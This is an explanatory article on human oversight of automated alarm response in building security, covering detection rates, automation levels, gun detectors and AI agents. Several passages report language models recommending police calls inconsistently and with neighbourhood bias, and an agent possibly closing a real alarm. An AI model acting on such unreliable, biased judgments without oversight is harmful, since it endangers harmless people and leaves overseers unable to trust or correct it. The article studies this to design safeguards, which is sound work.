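# Human oversight of automated response in physical security systems

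## What a physical security system does between alarm and response

A physical security system combines sensors, cameras, locks, software, operators and responders to protect a place, such as an office, school, airport or military base, and the people in it. When sensors and software raise an alarm, an operator on site or at a remote monitoring centre decides what it means. The response can range from a recorded warning over a loudspeaker to the arrival of armed police. Usually a person decides whether to send anyone. Software now starts some responses by itself, so designers and inspectors have to judge whether people can still catch its mistakes in time.

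Suppose somebody forces a side door of an office building at two in the morning. Each outside door has a card reader and a camera above it, one guard is on patrol, and an operator is watching the alarms.

### From the door switch to the reset

The first device in the chain is a switch on the door frame that registers only whether the door is open or shut. The "door forced" alarm on the operator's screen is therefore an inference. The access control system, which reads staff cards and releases the locks, raises it when the door opens without a valid card read outside or an exit request inside. An exit request comes from a switch in the handle, a push button or a motion sensor above the door, and it briefly suspends the alarm so that a person leaving does not set it off.

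The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Security Systems* (2025), a design standard for military buildings that use much of the same hardware as an office would, describes one way this arrangement can fail. When a door has a magnetic lock and a motion sensor, an employee walking past on the inside releases the lock with an audible click, and a person waiting outside can pull the door open. The same movement suspends the alarm, so the intruder would not set it off. Conversely, if the sensor misses a cleaner on the way out, the operator gets the same "door forced" alarm that a burglar with a crowbar would cause.

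A control panel sends the alarm over the network to a server, which forwards it to the operator's workstation. The Department of Defense accepts a delay of three to ten seconds for most systems. It also requires an immediate alarm when any of these connections breaks, because operators otherwise couldn't tell a cut cable from a lack of alarms.

The operator's screen shows which door triggered the alarm, the type of alarm and, if the cameras and alarm system share data, video of the door. The most useful footage often comes from before the alarm, typically the preceding ten to fifteen seconds, because it shows who or what opened the door. A fixed camera will have recorded those seconds, but a camera that pans and zooms may have been pointing elsewhere.

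The next step is assessment, which means finding out what caused the alarm. Security engineers count it as part of detection. Sandia National Laboratories (2024), a US nuclear weapons laboratory that has worked on guarding nuclear sites since the 1940s, states the rule as "no assessment = no detection". Nobody sets off to stop a burglar until somebody has established that the alarm means there is one. The locked doors further inside delay the burglar, but assessment uses up some of that delay, and the responders have to arrive in the time that remains.

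People assess alarms because they are considered good at working out the cause once electronics have alerted them, but poor at detecting intruders unprompted (Furgal, 2008). Furgal's *Introduction to Alarm Assessment*, a Sandia training module, puts the probability that a person watching an area will detect an intruder without an alarm at 0.1 to 0.2. The module describes this range as "generally given", so it is more a convention of the trade than a measurement. The Department of Defense requires sensors to have a detection probability of at least 0.95.

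The operator can assess an alarm by video, or send a guard or the police to look. Video is almost immediate, but fog, bad lighting and blind spots degrade it. A guard can assess and respond in one visit, but may take a long time to arrive, and one guard can handle only a few nuisance alarms (false alarms with a real but harmless cause, such as an animal or rain). Some assessments remain inconclusive. In one of Furgal's exercises, the video is not working properly, so the operator sends a patrol, which radios that it has arrived and then goes silent for a minute. Trainees have to say at which step detection ended.

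The cause of the side door alarm might be an unannounced maintenance crew, but deciding that is harder than it sounds. Speed, Woo and colleagues, in *Human Factors in Security* (2018), interviewed people who knew the operator's job at a site with many sensors and broke it down into 10 goals, 12 critical decisions and the 63 pieces of information those decisions needed. The interviewees asked for the exact location of each alarm and the type of sensor. The researchers thought they wanted to find out whether the alarms traced a path from the perimeter towards the thing worth protecting. Wind and rain set off sensors at random, and animals wander, but a forced side door followed by movement in the corridor and then outside the server room would suggest an intruder.

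An operator who concludes that the threat is real tells the responders what has happened and where before they arrive, and updates them on the way. At the sites that Speed and colleagues have in mind, the operator keeps coordinating until a commander reaches the scene. A commercial monitoring centre works from a script. Under the *Commercial Dispatch Procedures* of Per Mar Security, a US alarm company, staff take no action on an opening at an irregular hour if a closing signal follows immediately; otherwise they call the site and ask for a password. For a hold-up alarm, staff dispatch the police first, wait fifteen minutes, and then call the police for an update. Assessment can therefore happen during a response as well as before it, depending on how much harm a delay would do.

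Once the guard or the police have dealt with whoever is there, somebody has to restore the system. Per Mar Security's script for calling out the fire department ends with an instruction to make sure that all zones are reset. This step is easy to skip late at night, but a door left open cannot signal a second opening, so the next intruder would walk through it undetected.

### Which steps went to machines first

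Physical security systems first automated detection and the transmission and display of alarms. In a standard it has since withdrawn, the Department of Defense (2006) gave two reasons for automating detection: it would cut the cost of guards, and human operators suffer from "monitoring fatigue". Speed and colleagues describe the field's standard design as one that automates every part of detection and leaves assessment and response to people. Some physical actions were also automated early, such as releasing a lock for a valid card without anyone's approval.

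Vendors now sell automation for the steps between alarm and response. *Automated Alarm Escalation in Physical Security* (July 2026), from the US company Ambient.ai, describes rules that send an alarm from a door forced at 2 a.m. to someone who can act, rather than leaving it in a queue. The company's *Alarm Management Explained* (August 2026) recommends pairing each "Door Forced Open" event with the camera that covers the door, and giving emergency dispatchers a score for how far checks have confirmed the alarm. Both are sales pages, so they are fair evidence of what a building owner can buy but poor evidence of how well it works.

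Even for detection, newer methods have not replaced older ones everywhere. The Department of Defense allows video analytics, software that picks out people or movement in camera images, as an intrusion sensor only where unusual site conditions make every other type of sensor questionable. For most common uses, it considers traditional sensors better on detection, nuisance alarms and cost.

### Four outcomes and three rates

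Any device that sorts events into "alarm" and "no alarm" can be right or wrong in either case. The vocabulary below comes from signal detection theory. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) applies it to airport staff looking for weapons in bags, and the same terms apply equally to doors.

| | Real threat | Harmless cause |
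|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Hit: a burglar forces the door and the alarm sounds | False alarm: a cleaner leaves and the alarm sounds |
| **No alarm** | Miss: a burglar gets in and nothing sounds | Correct rejection: a cleaner leaves and nothing sounds |

Three rates follow from the table:

- Hit rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses), the share of real threats that raise an alarm.
- False alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct rejections), the share of harmless cases that raise one.
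- Positive predictive value = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms), the share of alarms that turn out to be real threats.

The operator directly experiences the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are real. It can be low even when the hit rate and false alarm rate look excellent, mostly because real events are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a landlord's buildings have 20 forced doors in a year and 10,000 harmless events that resemble one. A hit rate of 95% gives 19 hits, and a false alarm rate of 1% gives 100 false alarms, so 16% of the 119 alarms are real. With 200 forced doors, the same equipment would have a positive predictive value of 66%.

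The Department of Defense uses "false alarm" only for an alarm whose cause nobody can determine, and counts nuisance alarms separately. It also sets its limits as counts, such as an average of no more than three nuisance alarms and one false alarm a month for an indoor sensor. Nobody can convert these counts into a false alarm rate without knowing how many harmless events did not set off the sensor.

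A door switch has only two states, but most sensors measure something continuous. On average, wind produces weaker signals in a vibration sensor on the side door than a crowbar does, but the ranges overlap because a gust can shake the door harder than a patient burglar. The installer has to pick a threshold above which the sensor raises an alarm. Lowering it detects more burglars but also causes more false alarms. If the sensor raises an alarm at every vibration, its hit rate and false alarm rate are both 100%.

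Signal detection theory puts a number on how far apart the two ranges lie:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Moving the threshold does not change d′ if the signals from threats and from harmless causes form bell curves of equal width. A hit rate of 95% with a false alarm rate of 1% gives a d′ of about 4, and so does a hit rate of 99% with a false alarm rate of 5%. For the landlord, moving the threshold to raise the hit rate from 95% to 99% would mean 500 false alarms a year instead of 100, and a positive predictive value of about 4%. Only a better sensor, or a second source of information such as the camera, can improve one rate without worsening the other.

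In practice, raising the detection rate can add more false alarms than equal-width curves predict. Sterchi and colleagues had 31 professional airport screeners inspect 128 X-ray images, sometimes deciding as usual and sometimes told to call a bag suspicious more readily. That instruction lowered d′, which should stay the same if the curves have equal width. A likely reason is that prohibited items vary a lot in how hard they are to see. Under the unequal curves that fitted those screeners better, raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% would raise the false alarm rate from 1% to roughly 12%. An installer would have to measure whether a door sensor behaves like a person reading X-rays.

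### Where the person stands

An automated response has a "human in the loop" when it waits for a person's approval. For example, the software might propose calling the police to the side door and place the call only if the operator agrees. The response has a "human on the loop" when it proceeds unless a person stops it. In that case, the software might announce that it will call the police in thirty seconds, and the operator can cancel.

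Siewert, Wetherall and colleagues (2025) use computability theory, the mathematics of what programs can and cannot work out, to distinguish three ways a person can be "in the loop". In the first, the person only monitors while the program produces its result. In the second, the program does its work and the person answers a single question at the end. In the third, the person and program go back and forth, with each answer shaping what comes next. An operator who gets a box marked "Call police? Yes / No" has the second arrangement. One who can replay the video, speak through the intercom and check the corridor sensors before answering has something close to the third, and is much more likely to notice that the suspected burglar is a cleaner.

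An older and finer scale, with ten levels of automation, comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles. The table summarizes the levels as they apply to one action, calling the police to the side door.

| Level | What the software does | At the forced door |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator works out what to do and does it |
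| 2 | Offers every option | A list of all possible responses appears |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The list shrinks to "send guard" and "call police" |
| 4 | Suggests one | "Call police" appears; the operator makes the call |
| 5 | Acts if the operator approves | The call goes out when the operator presses a button |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The call goes out after thirty seconds unless the operator cancels |
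| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | The call goes out and a notice appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request | The call goes out; the operator can look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if its own rules say so | The call goes out; a notice may or may not appear |
| 10 | Acts entirely on its own | The call goes out and the operator has no part in it |

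Level 5 corresponds to a human in the loop and level 6 to a human on the loop. From level 7 upwards, the operator can at best undo an action after the system has taken it. The operator may be able to recall a patrol car that is still on its way, but cannot take back a warning that the loudspeaker has already played.

Researchers still sort systems by this scale. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied it to data analysis software and found only five of the ten levels. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman objects that a single line from human control to full automation forces designers to trade one for the other, when a good design might have plenty of both. He also quotes Sheridan's own surprise, in 2000, that the levels "have been taken more seriously than were expected".

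*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation, so a single number for a whole security system would hide a lot. In the office building, gathering is almost entirely automatic, since the switch reports the opening and the camera view appears without anyone's permission. Analysis is partly automatic, with software checking the opening against the card records and the operator looking at the video. The operator also chooses the action and carries it out by radio or telephone.

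When the owner adds software that reviews the video and ranks the alarms, the operator still formally chooses the response. But the operator may never get to make that choice if the software labels a clip "cleaner" and moves it to the bottom of the queue. A designer who asks only whether a person approves the response will overlook this, because the software affects the outcome one stage earlier, in the analysis.

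The operator can then fail as a safeguard in two opposite ways. The first is to ignore a true alarm. After a month of alarms set off by draughts and late cleaners, the operator may assume that tonight's forced door is another false one. Speed and colleagues give this error, reading every alarm as a nuisance or false one, as an example of an operator misunderstanding the state of the site. Alarm fatigue, a weakening reaction to alarms after many false ones, can lead to this error. The second is to accept a false alarm. For example, the software labels a cleaner an intruder, the operator approves the call without opening the video, and police officers run into the building to confront the cleaner. Relying on the system instead of checking for oneself is usually called automation bias.

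If the system needs an operator's approval to call the police, an inattentive operator can leave a real burglary without a response. If the system calls the police unless the operator cancels, the same inattention can send them to a false alarm, such as one set off by a cleaner.

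## Writing the response logic: fixed rules, learned detectors and AI agents

Someone has to decide in advance how a security system will respond to an event such as a forced door. A designer can write the response as a fixed rule. If no switch can detect the threat, as with a gun, a learned detector (software trained on example images) can trigger the response. Vendors now also sell AI agents, in which a language model interprets the situation and selects the next step. The method used strongly affects how much a person can check before or after the event.

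### A fixed rule for the side door

Programmers call the usual form an event-condition-action rule. When an event happens and certain conditions hold, the software takes an action. An invented rule for the office building might look like this.

| Part of the rule | Setting |
|---|---|
| Event | The side door opens without a valid card read outside or an exit request inside |
| Schedule | 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. on weekdays, all day at weekends |
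| First action | Show the operator the door video from 15 seconds before the opening, at medium priority |
| Confirmation | The corridor motion sensor registers movement within 30 seconds |
| Action if confirmed | Raise the alarm to top priority, lock the stairwell and server room against entry from the corridor, play a recorded warning |
| Timer | The operator has 60 seconds from the confirmation to answer |
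| Default if nobody answers | Message the guard to go to the door and phone the supervisor |
| If not confirmed | Keep the alarm at medium priority; the guard checks the door on the next round |

Suppose the door opens at 2:00:00 and the corridor sensor registers movement at 2:00:12. The inner doors lock at once, without anyone's approval. The guard gets a message at 2:01:12 unless the operator has answered by then, so the operator is on the loop for that step. The default deserves as much thought as the main action, because it determines what happens when the operator is busy with another building.

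The corridor sensor screens out a faulty switch or a door that the wind has blown open. It doesn't distinguish a burglar from a cleaner, since both walk down the corridor. A burglar who stands in the doorway for 31 seconds gets the medium-priority treatment. Requiring two sensors to agree tends to lose some detections in this way, a trade-off that designers at nuclear sites also face.

A second rule, which any fire officer would want, releases every door on the escape routes when the fire alarm sounds. At two in the morning, a smoke detector goes off and the doors release. Firefighters arrive and break open the side door. There is no card read or exit request, it is night, and people are moving in the corridor, so the first rule locks the stairwell in front of the firefighters. If the door controller follows the latest command, the stairwell stays locked.

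The designer can rank the rules so that no security rule may lock a door while the fire alarm is active. But then a burglar can open the stairwell by setting off the fire alarm. A better fix suspends only the locking and keeps the video, the alarm and the message to the guard. Reading either rule alone would not have revealed this conflict. A building with 40 rules has 780 pairs to compare, although only rules that command the same door, loudspeaker or person can clash directly.

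### From video frame to gun alert

*A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) describes a weapon detector whose published code makes it easier to follow than a commercial one. Dumitru and Spînu trained a neural network on 14,336 images from two public collections and grouped guns, knives and blunt objects into a single class, "weapon". They also kept pictures of phones, wallets, banknotes and bank cards with nothing marked in them, so training counted any weapon the network found in those pictures as an error.

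In use, the network takes in one video frame at a time and returns rectangles around anything that resembles a weapon, each with a score between 0 and 1. The software discards rectangles that score below 0.7. It raises an alarm only if a rectangle stays in roughly the same place over several consecutive frames, then suppresses repeat alarms for the same camera and object during a cooldown period.

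The object has to be big enough in the picture for any of this to work. ZeroEyes, a US company that sells gun detection for existing security cameras, says that as a rule of thumb the object should fill at least 0.1% of the pixels in the frame, with adequate lighting. In a high-definition frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, that is a patch of about 45 by 45 pixels. The company's detector does not find holstered or concealed guns.

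The waiting step matters because single frames produce many errors. Dumitru and Spînu measured its effect on their fire and smoke detector. On 25 harmless video clips, the raw detector raised an alarm in 13, and the full procedure, which also filters by size and colour, in one. It still caught 23 of the 24 real fires. That is an impressive improvement on a small sample, but it doesn't carry over automatically to guns, which may be in view for only a moment. A patent application assigned to ZeroEyes, Sulzer, Lahiff and Day (2020), in *Intelligent Video Surveillance System and Method*, gives as an example a filter that passes only events longer than one second with a score of 97.5%. A setting like that would miss a pistol that someone pulls out and hides again within half a second. (It is an example in an application, and the product may use other values.)

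Requiring a detection to persist across several frames also helps less than it would if errors were independent. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so an object that resembles a gun in one will usually resemble a gun in the next. A detector that is wrong in one frame out of a hundred will therefore be wrong three frames in a row more often than the one time in a million expected from independent errors. Dumitru and Spînu found the same problem with number plates. Pooling the readings from many frames raised the number of clips with a correct plate from 22 to 27 out of 33, but the software had misread the remaining plates in almost every frame. A gun detector at a Maryland high school may have made this kind of persistent error in October 2025, when it classified a bag of chips as a firearm.

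More context can remove some of these errors. In an example from *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025), a detector labelled a student's book as a gun until it also took the student's posture into account. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026) describes a system that passes a detector's output to a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and writes an assessment of the threat.

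### Why a score of 90% is not a 90% chance of a gun

A score of "weapon, 90%" is a probability only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the objects scoring 0.9 really are weapons. An operator will naturally read it as a probability either way. A neural network's last layer squeezes every output into the range from 0 to 1. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) points out that this step doesn't guarantee calibration, and shows a vehicle-recognition network whose scores lay too close to 0 and 1. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) found every detector it examined miscalibrated. One, a pedestrian detector, was overconfident at every score, and more so towards the edges of the picture.

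An engineer can correct the scores against a set of labelled images. The correction works for similar images but often fails when the detector moves to a new setting, according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026). A school's cameras, for example, may hang higher than the ones that took the training images, or face a glass door with the sun behind it.

Even a detector that was perfectly calibrated on its test images would give the wrong probability at a school, because real threats are rare there. Most of the landlord's alarms were false for the same reason. Dumitru and Spînu's detector had a positive predictive value of 94.3% on its test images, but 1,747 of those 2,191 images (80%) contained a weapon.

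*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), which deals with medical predictions, sets out the correction for a change in how common the thing is. It is easiest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

odds at the site = odds in the test × (odds of a gun at the site before scoring ÷ odds of a gun in the test before scoring)

As a hypothetical example, suppose half the objects in the test were guns, but only one in every thousand objects the detector scores at the school is a gun. In the test, a calibrated score of 0.9 means the odds are 9 to 1 that the object is a gun. At the school, the same score gives odds of 9 × (1/999), or about 0.009, so the chance that the object is a gun is just under 1%. This calculation assumes that guns and harmless objects each get the same range of scores in both places. The change of cameras alone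 could make this assumption false.

The score is still useful. The designer needs some number to set a threshold on, and if the detector works at all, an object that scores 0.9 is more likely to be a gun than one that scores 0.5. But showing the score as a percentage is misleading, because it looks like the probability that the object is a gun. To estimate that probability for a score of 0.9 at a particular school, someone would have to count how many alerts at that score were real, and most schools will never have a real one.

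### How an AI agent handles the same door

An agent works through tools, which are software functions that the language model can call. At the side door, the agent might first request the frames from before the alarm and have a vision-language model describe them. The description might be that a person in a dark jacket pulls the door open and walks in carrying a bucket. The agent could then fetch the card records and find that a cleaner's card opened the front entrance at 1:40. It might conclude that the cleaner came back in through a door that had not latched, and close the alarm with a written explanation. If the person had been carrying a crowbar, the agent could have called the police or composed a spoken warning for the loudspeaker that mentioned the dark jacket.

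No designer wrote a rule about buckets, and that is the attraction. A fixed rule would have locked the stairwell on the cleaner.

How control rooms use such software is harder to establish than what vendors offer. *Seeing More, Doing More* (Webber, 2025) reports on a panel of video analytics suppliers and an alarm company owner. They described software that filters out branches moving in the wind, cuts video clips and fills in reports. Operators still had to decide, often within seconds, whether a person on the property was a threat. *AI agents in physical security*, an undated trade article on protecting cameras and door controllers against hackers, quotes an expert at the security company Kaspersky who calls fully autonomous response "more aspirational than practical for now". The expert adds that most organisations let AI support a human decision.

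The marketing is well ahead of this. Ambient.ai, whose alarm escalation product came up earlier, announced in August 2026 that it was adding "agentic intelligence" to how security teams monitor and investigate, according to *Ambient.ai unveils agentic physical security*. SecurityInfoWatch's *The Agentic Security Operations Center* (2026), a sponsored webinar from December, promotes autonomous investigation, triage and response. Such offers have a technical basis, since agents increasingly operate security platforms through the same programming interfaces as other software, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *How AI Is Rewriting the Economics of Physical Security* (2026). There appear to be no independent counts of how often agents mistakenly close a real alarm or confront somebody harmless, so for now buyers have to rely on tests of the underlying models.

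### Would a language model call the police?

*As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024) reports the earliest substantial test, on models that are now several generations old. The test used 928 videos that owners of Amazon Ring doorbell cameras had shared publicly in 2019, each showing one person near a home. Paid annotators labelled what the person was doing. In 39% of the videos it was a theft or break-in, and in the rest the person was waiting at the door, leaving or talking to a resident. The researchers gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet up to ten frames from each video and asked either "Is there a crime happening?" or "Should the police be called?". They asked each model each question three times per video.

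The models rarely answered that a crime was happening. Gemini never did, GPT-4 did in 0.5% of its answers and Claude in 12.3%. Yet Gemini and Claude recommended calling the police in about 45% of cases, and GPT-4 in 20% of those where it did not refuse to answer. One video showed a visitor looking at some papers while waiting at a door. GPT-4 answered that no crime was happening, but when asked whether to call the police, it said yes because the person might be stealing mail.

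On videos without a crime, GPT-4 recommended calling the police 11.9% of the time, Gemini 38.5% and Claude 43.0%. The response counts imply that on videos with a crime, Gemini did so about 58% of the time and Claude about 47%. If an annotated crime counts as a real threat, these rates give a d′ of roughly 0.5 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude, where 0 would mean the recommendation was unrelated to whether there was a crime. This is a strict standard, since residents may reasonably call the police about something that is not yet a crime, and the researchers themselves treat the police question as having no correct answer. But its strictness would not explain why the models disagreed with each other. GPT-4 and Gemini gave different kinds of answer on 30% of the videos, and GPT-4 and Claude on 77%.

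Jain and colleagues also found that GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police in neighbourhoods with more white residents, after allowing for the activity, the time of day and other factors. Nothing in the question identified the neighbourhood. The person's skin tone did not make any of the models more likely to recommend calling the police. The activity, the setting and the neighbourhood together explained at most 37% of the variation in the answers.

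Newer models do much better on a related test. *OpenHome* (Wang, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the camera maker Wyze, tested 32 models on 2,254 multiple-choice questions about 1,118 home camera clips. In 171 of the questions, the model had to pick the right response for the homeowner from four options, and doing nothing was sometimes correct. Guessing would get 25% of these right. Gemini 4 Argon got 89.5%, GPT-6 Astra got 86.5%, and GPT-4o, which is closer in age to the models in the Ring study, got 55.0%.

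This is strong evidence that models have become better at judging such scenes, but it does not provide a false alarm rate for police calls. The models chose from a list that always included the right answer, whereas an agent has to come up with a response itself. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, two of the four best performers, had also helped to draft the questions, although people checked the facts against the video. Even the best model got only about two thirds of the questions right when it had to count things or put events in order. At the side door, the order of events helps to distinguish a probable cleaner, who comes out and goes back in, from a probable thief, who goes in and then comes out with a computer.

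A model can also achieve a high detection rate by raising an alarm at nearly everything. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) tested vision-language models on photographs from construction sites. On one safety rule about workers near machines, a model called Qwen had a hit rate of 93% and a false alarm rate of 89%. It labelled almost any worker shown with a machine as in danger, however far apart they were. A security agent could make the same error by treating any person near a door at night as an intruder, and a test made up mostly of burglaries would not reveal it.

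Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, tested for unequal treatment in text rather than video. They wrote 15 pairs of emergency call transcripts that differed in only one detail about a person, such as their gender or whether they wore a turban. Eleven models then assigned each call one of five police priority levels. Changing the detail shifted the priority by an average of 0.015 of a level for violence in progress and 0.207 for ambiguous calls, such as someone loitering. A door alarm at night is much more like the ambiguous calls than like violence in progress. The direction of the shift also varied. A Muslim name or Islamic dress raised the priority of an abandoned bag at a subway station but lowered that of a man standing near a monument.

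### What a person can inspect, reproduce and change

| | Fixed rules | Learned detector | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect beforehand | Read the rules and try combinations of conditions | Measure error rates on footage from the site | Read the instructions and permissions; try many scenes |
| Reproduce afterwards | Replay the event log with the same version of the rules | Rerun the same frames, model version and threshold | Rerun the stored inputs and model version; the answer may still differ |
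| Change safely | Edit one rule and retest those that share its devices | Move the threshold; after retraining, test everything again | Test everything again after a new model or new wording |

Decisions made by all three are a little harder to reconstruct than the table suggests. Replaying a rule requires the exact time of each signal, because a corridor movement at 29 seconds leads to a different action from one at 31. With a detector, the recording may not match what the software processed at the time. Dumitru and Spînu's system drops incoming frames when it is overloaded, so an investigator who runs the complete video through the same network could get an alert that the system never raised. To avoid this, the system would have to store the frames and scores behind each decision.

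An AI agent may respond differently to identical inputs. Jain and colleagues set their models to give nearly the same answer each time, but the three runs still disagreed on 0.8% of videos for GPT-4, 5.4% for Claude and 9.9% for Gemini. Guey and colleagues removed the deliberate randomness and varied only the caller's opening and closing phrases, such as "Hi, can you hear me?", and some priorities still changed. An agent's written explanation doesn't establish why it responded as it did, because the explanation is another output of the same model. In cybersecurity, where agents also sort alerts, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) cites earlier research in which models asked to check their own unsupported conclusions often failed to correct them.

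Designers have the least evidence to guide them when they change an agent. Gemini went from never answering yes to answering yes nearly half the time when the question changed from "Is there a crime?" to "Should the police be called?" Replacing one model in the Ring study with another would have changed the kind of answer on at least 30% of the videos. A supplier that updates the model behind an agent may therefore change the response at every door in the building without any change to the customer's settings.

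### Fixed rules around a learned detector

A common compromise uses a learned detector to identify events and fixed rules to control the response. Omnilert, another seller of gun detection, says its software identifies a possible firearm, a trained person examines the image and clip, and only a confirmed threat starts the automated steps that notify the police and warn people on site. ZeroEyes works in a similar way, with its own analysts doing the check. Because the analysts filter out false alarms, the company accepts more of them from the detector in order to find more guns. That is reasonable only as long as the rules hold back the entire automated response until the analyst has answered.

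When a score stays above 0.7 for one second, a school's rules might allow the system to show an operator a clip but take no other action. Locking the classrooms would require the operator's confirmation, however high the score. Unlike the network, these rules are readable, so anyone can work out the worst that a false detection could cause without a person's involvement.

The same arrangement can also hide alarms from operators. In 2018, Galiardi, Verzi and colleagues proposed this in *Physical Security Assessment Using Temporal Machine Learning* for sites like Sandia's, where nuisance alarms overwhelm operators. When a sensor goes off, a learned classifier examines the video. If it classifies the alarm as false or a nuisance with high confidence, the system logs the alarm without showing it to the operator. If it confidently classifies the alarm as an intrusion, the alarm goes straight to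 the operator. When confidence is lower, the operator reviews the classifier's best guess. Their best classifier was right about 93% of the time at distinguishing people from empty background in video of a fence line. They did not report how well operators performed with this routing.

If the classifier is overconfident, that first branch will sometimes hide an alarm caused by a burglar because the classifier labelled it "animal". Fixed rules can also limit this, for example by preventing the system from hiding an alarm when a second sensor has gone off, and by sending the operator a random sample of hidden alarms.

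An agent needs the same kind of limits, enforced by software outside the language model. The model has to interpret an instruction such as "never unlock a door", but it cannot unlock anything if it has no access to the unlock function. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) tested this approach with a language model that sorted six invented computer security alerts. A software layer allowed the model only to read data and logged every decision. The model caught every real threat, while a set of fixed rules missed one, and neither escalated a harmless alert. Six alerts are too few to show much about accuracy, but the restriction on actions did not depend on the model being right. For a building, the restricted actions should include closing an alarm, because wrongly closing one can leave a burglar inside with nobody on the way.

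## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

The designer of a security system has to decide which actions by a detector or an agent should wait for a person's approval. Requiring approval for everything would delay even switching on the lights until an operator answered, but without any approval a false alarm could send armed police to confront a cleaner.

### Rating each action

The designer starts by listing every action the system can take, including quiet ones such as closing an alarm. Each action then gets four ratings:

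1. Harm if wrong: the worst plausible result if the cause of the alarm is harmless.
2. Harm if late: what gets worse while the action waits for an answer.
3. Reversibility: whether somebody can undo both the action and its effects. A door unlocks in a second, but a person who was crushed against it stays injured.
4. Time available: how long the action remains useful, compared with how long a proper check takes.

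Software can act alone when a wrong action does little harm and somebody can undo it. A person should approve an action that could do serious, permanent harm. When a wrong action and a delay are both dangerous, the designer should look for a smaller action that can start at once.

The table applies this to the office building. The lockdown row assumes an armed attacker during working hours, and the other rows assume a forced door at night. The ratings are judgments, and another site could reasonably reach different ones.

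| Action | Harm if wrong | Harm if late | Can somebody undo it? | Time available | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Slight loss of privacy | No footage to assess | Yes, by deleting it | None; it must start before the alarm | Software |
| Lighting | Slight annoyance | Poor video | Yes | Seconds | Software |
| Spoken warning | A cleaner is frightened or insulted | The burglar carries on | No | Under a minute | Software for a fixed, neutral message; a person for anything that accuses somebody |
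| Locking a door against entry | Somebody is shut out | The burglar gets further in | Yes | Seconds | Software; the operator can unlock it |
| Building lockdown | Panic, a crush, people shut in with an attacker | Deaths | The locks, but not the injuries | Seconds | Any trained person on site; software only in narrow cases |
| Sending a drone | Loss of privacy, a possible crash | The operator has no view of the intruder | Partly, by recalling it | A minute or two | Software over the owner's land unless the operator vetoes it |
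| Calling police | Officers confront a harmless person | The burglar escapes | Only until they arrive | Minutes | The operator approves |
| Using force | Death or injury | Possibly death, if the intruder is attacking somebody | No | Seconds | A person, every time |

Whether an action needs approval depends on what triggered it as well as on the action itself. A receptionist who presses a panic button during a hold-up has already judged that police are needed, so software can call them at once. When a door is forced at night, nobody has yet made that judgment. The list therefore needs a row for each combination of trigger and action.

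The choice of which actions need approval also affects the operator's job. Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as a basis for deciding what to automate because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. For example, an operator who rarely makes a certain kind of decision may lose the skill to make it.

### When a lockdown can start by itself

The case for acting quickly is strongest for lockdown. *Marauding Terrorist Attacks* (2021), guidance from the UK's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), says that most deaths in such attacks happen in the first few minutes, before the police can respond. It recommends letting trained guards and front-line staff start a lockdown without waiting for a senior colleague. It also says a gunshot detector could lock the doors automatically, which would be especially useful at a site without a control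 room. But it limits this to detectors that CPNI has approved and that have a low false alarm rate, which excludes a gun detector whose false alarm rate nobody has measured.

A second reason for caution, which a better detector would not remove, is that locking the doors can stop people escaping if the attacker is already in the building. Locking doors helps most when the attack begins outside, and CPNI warns that a badly implemented lockdown can increase the danger. The UK government's *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025 statutory guidance*, published in 2026, says that evacuation may be best if the threat seems to be inside, and lockdown or bringing people indoors may be best if it seems to be outside. A sensor that detects a shot may not show whether the attacker is inside or outside.

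A reasonable compromise is to automate only the response to an attack from outside. When an approved detector outside the building raises an alarm, the software locks the outer doors against entry and leaves the inner doors open so that people can move away from the attack. CPNI considers this the best option when every attacker is outside, and it regards a complicated set of separately locked zones as impractical at the speed of an attack. An alarm from inside goes to a person, who doesn't have to be in a control room because a panic button at reception takes about a second to press.

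Giving people more options can also slow them down. In one example in the statutory guidance, a bar has several evacuation procedures for different kinds of attack, and during a practice the staff cannot tell which one applies. The owner replaces them with a single procedure.

### What a check costs

For burglars and saboteurs, Sandia has had a way to estimate the cost of a check since the 1970s. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, presented the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, a method simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator. It gives the probability that responders interrupt an intruder before the intruder finishes. With one sensor, the formula is:

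probability of interruption = P(detection) × P(communication) × P(responders arrive in time)

Communication here means that the alarm reaches the responders. Sasser (1978), in *Users Guide for EASI Graphics*, sets out the mathematics of the last term. The time the intruder still needs and the time the responders need both vary, and the method assumes that they follow independent bell curves. The difference between them then follows a bell curve as well, so:

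P(responders arrive in time) = Φ((intruder's mean time − responders' mean time) ÷ √(intruder's SD² + responders' SD²))

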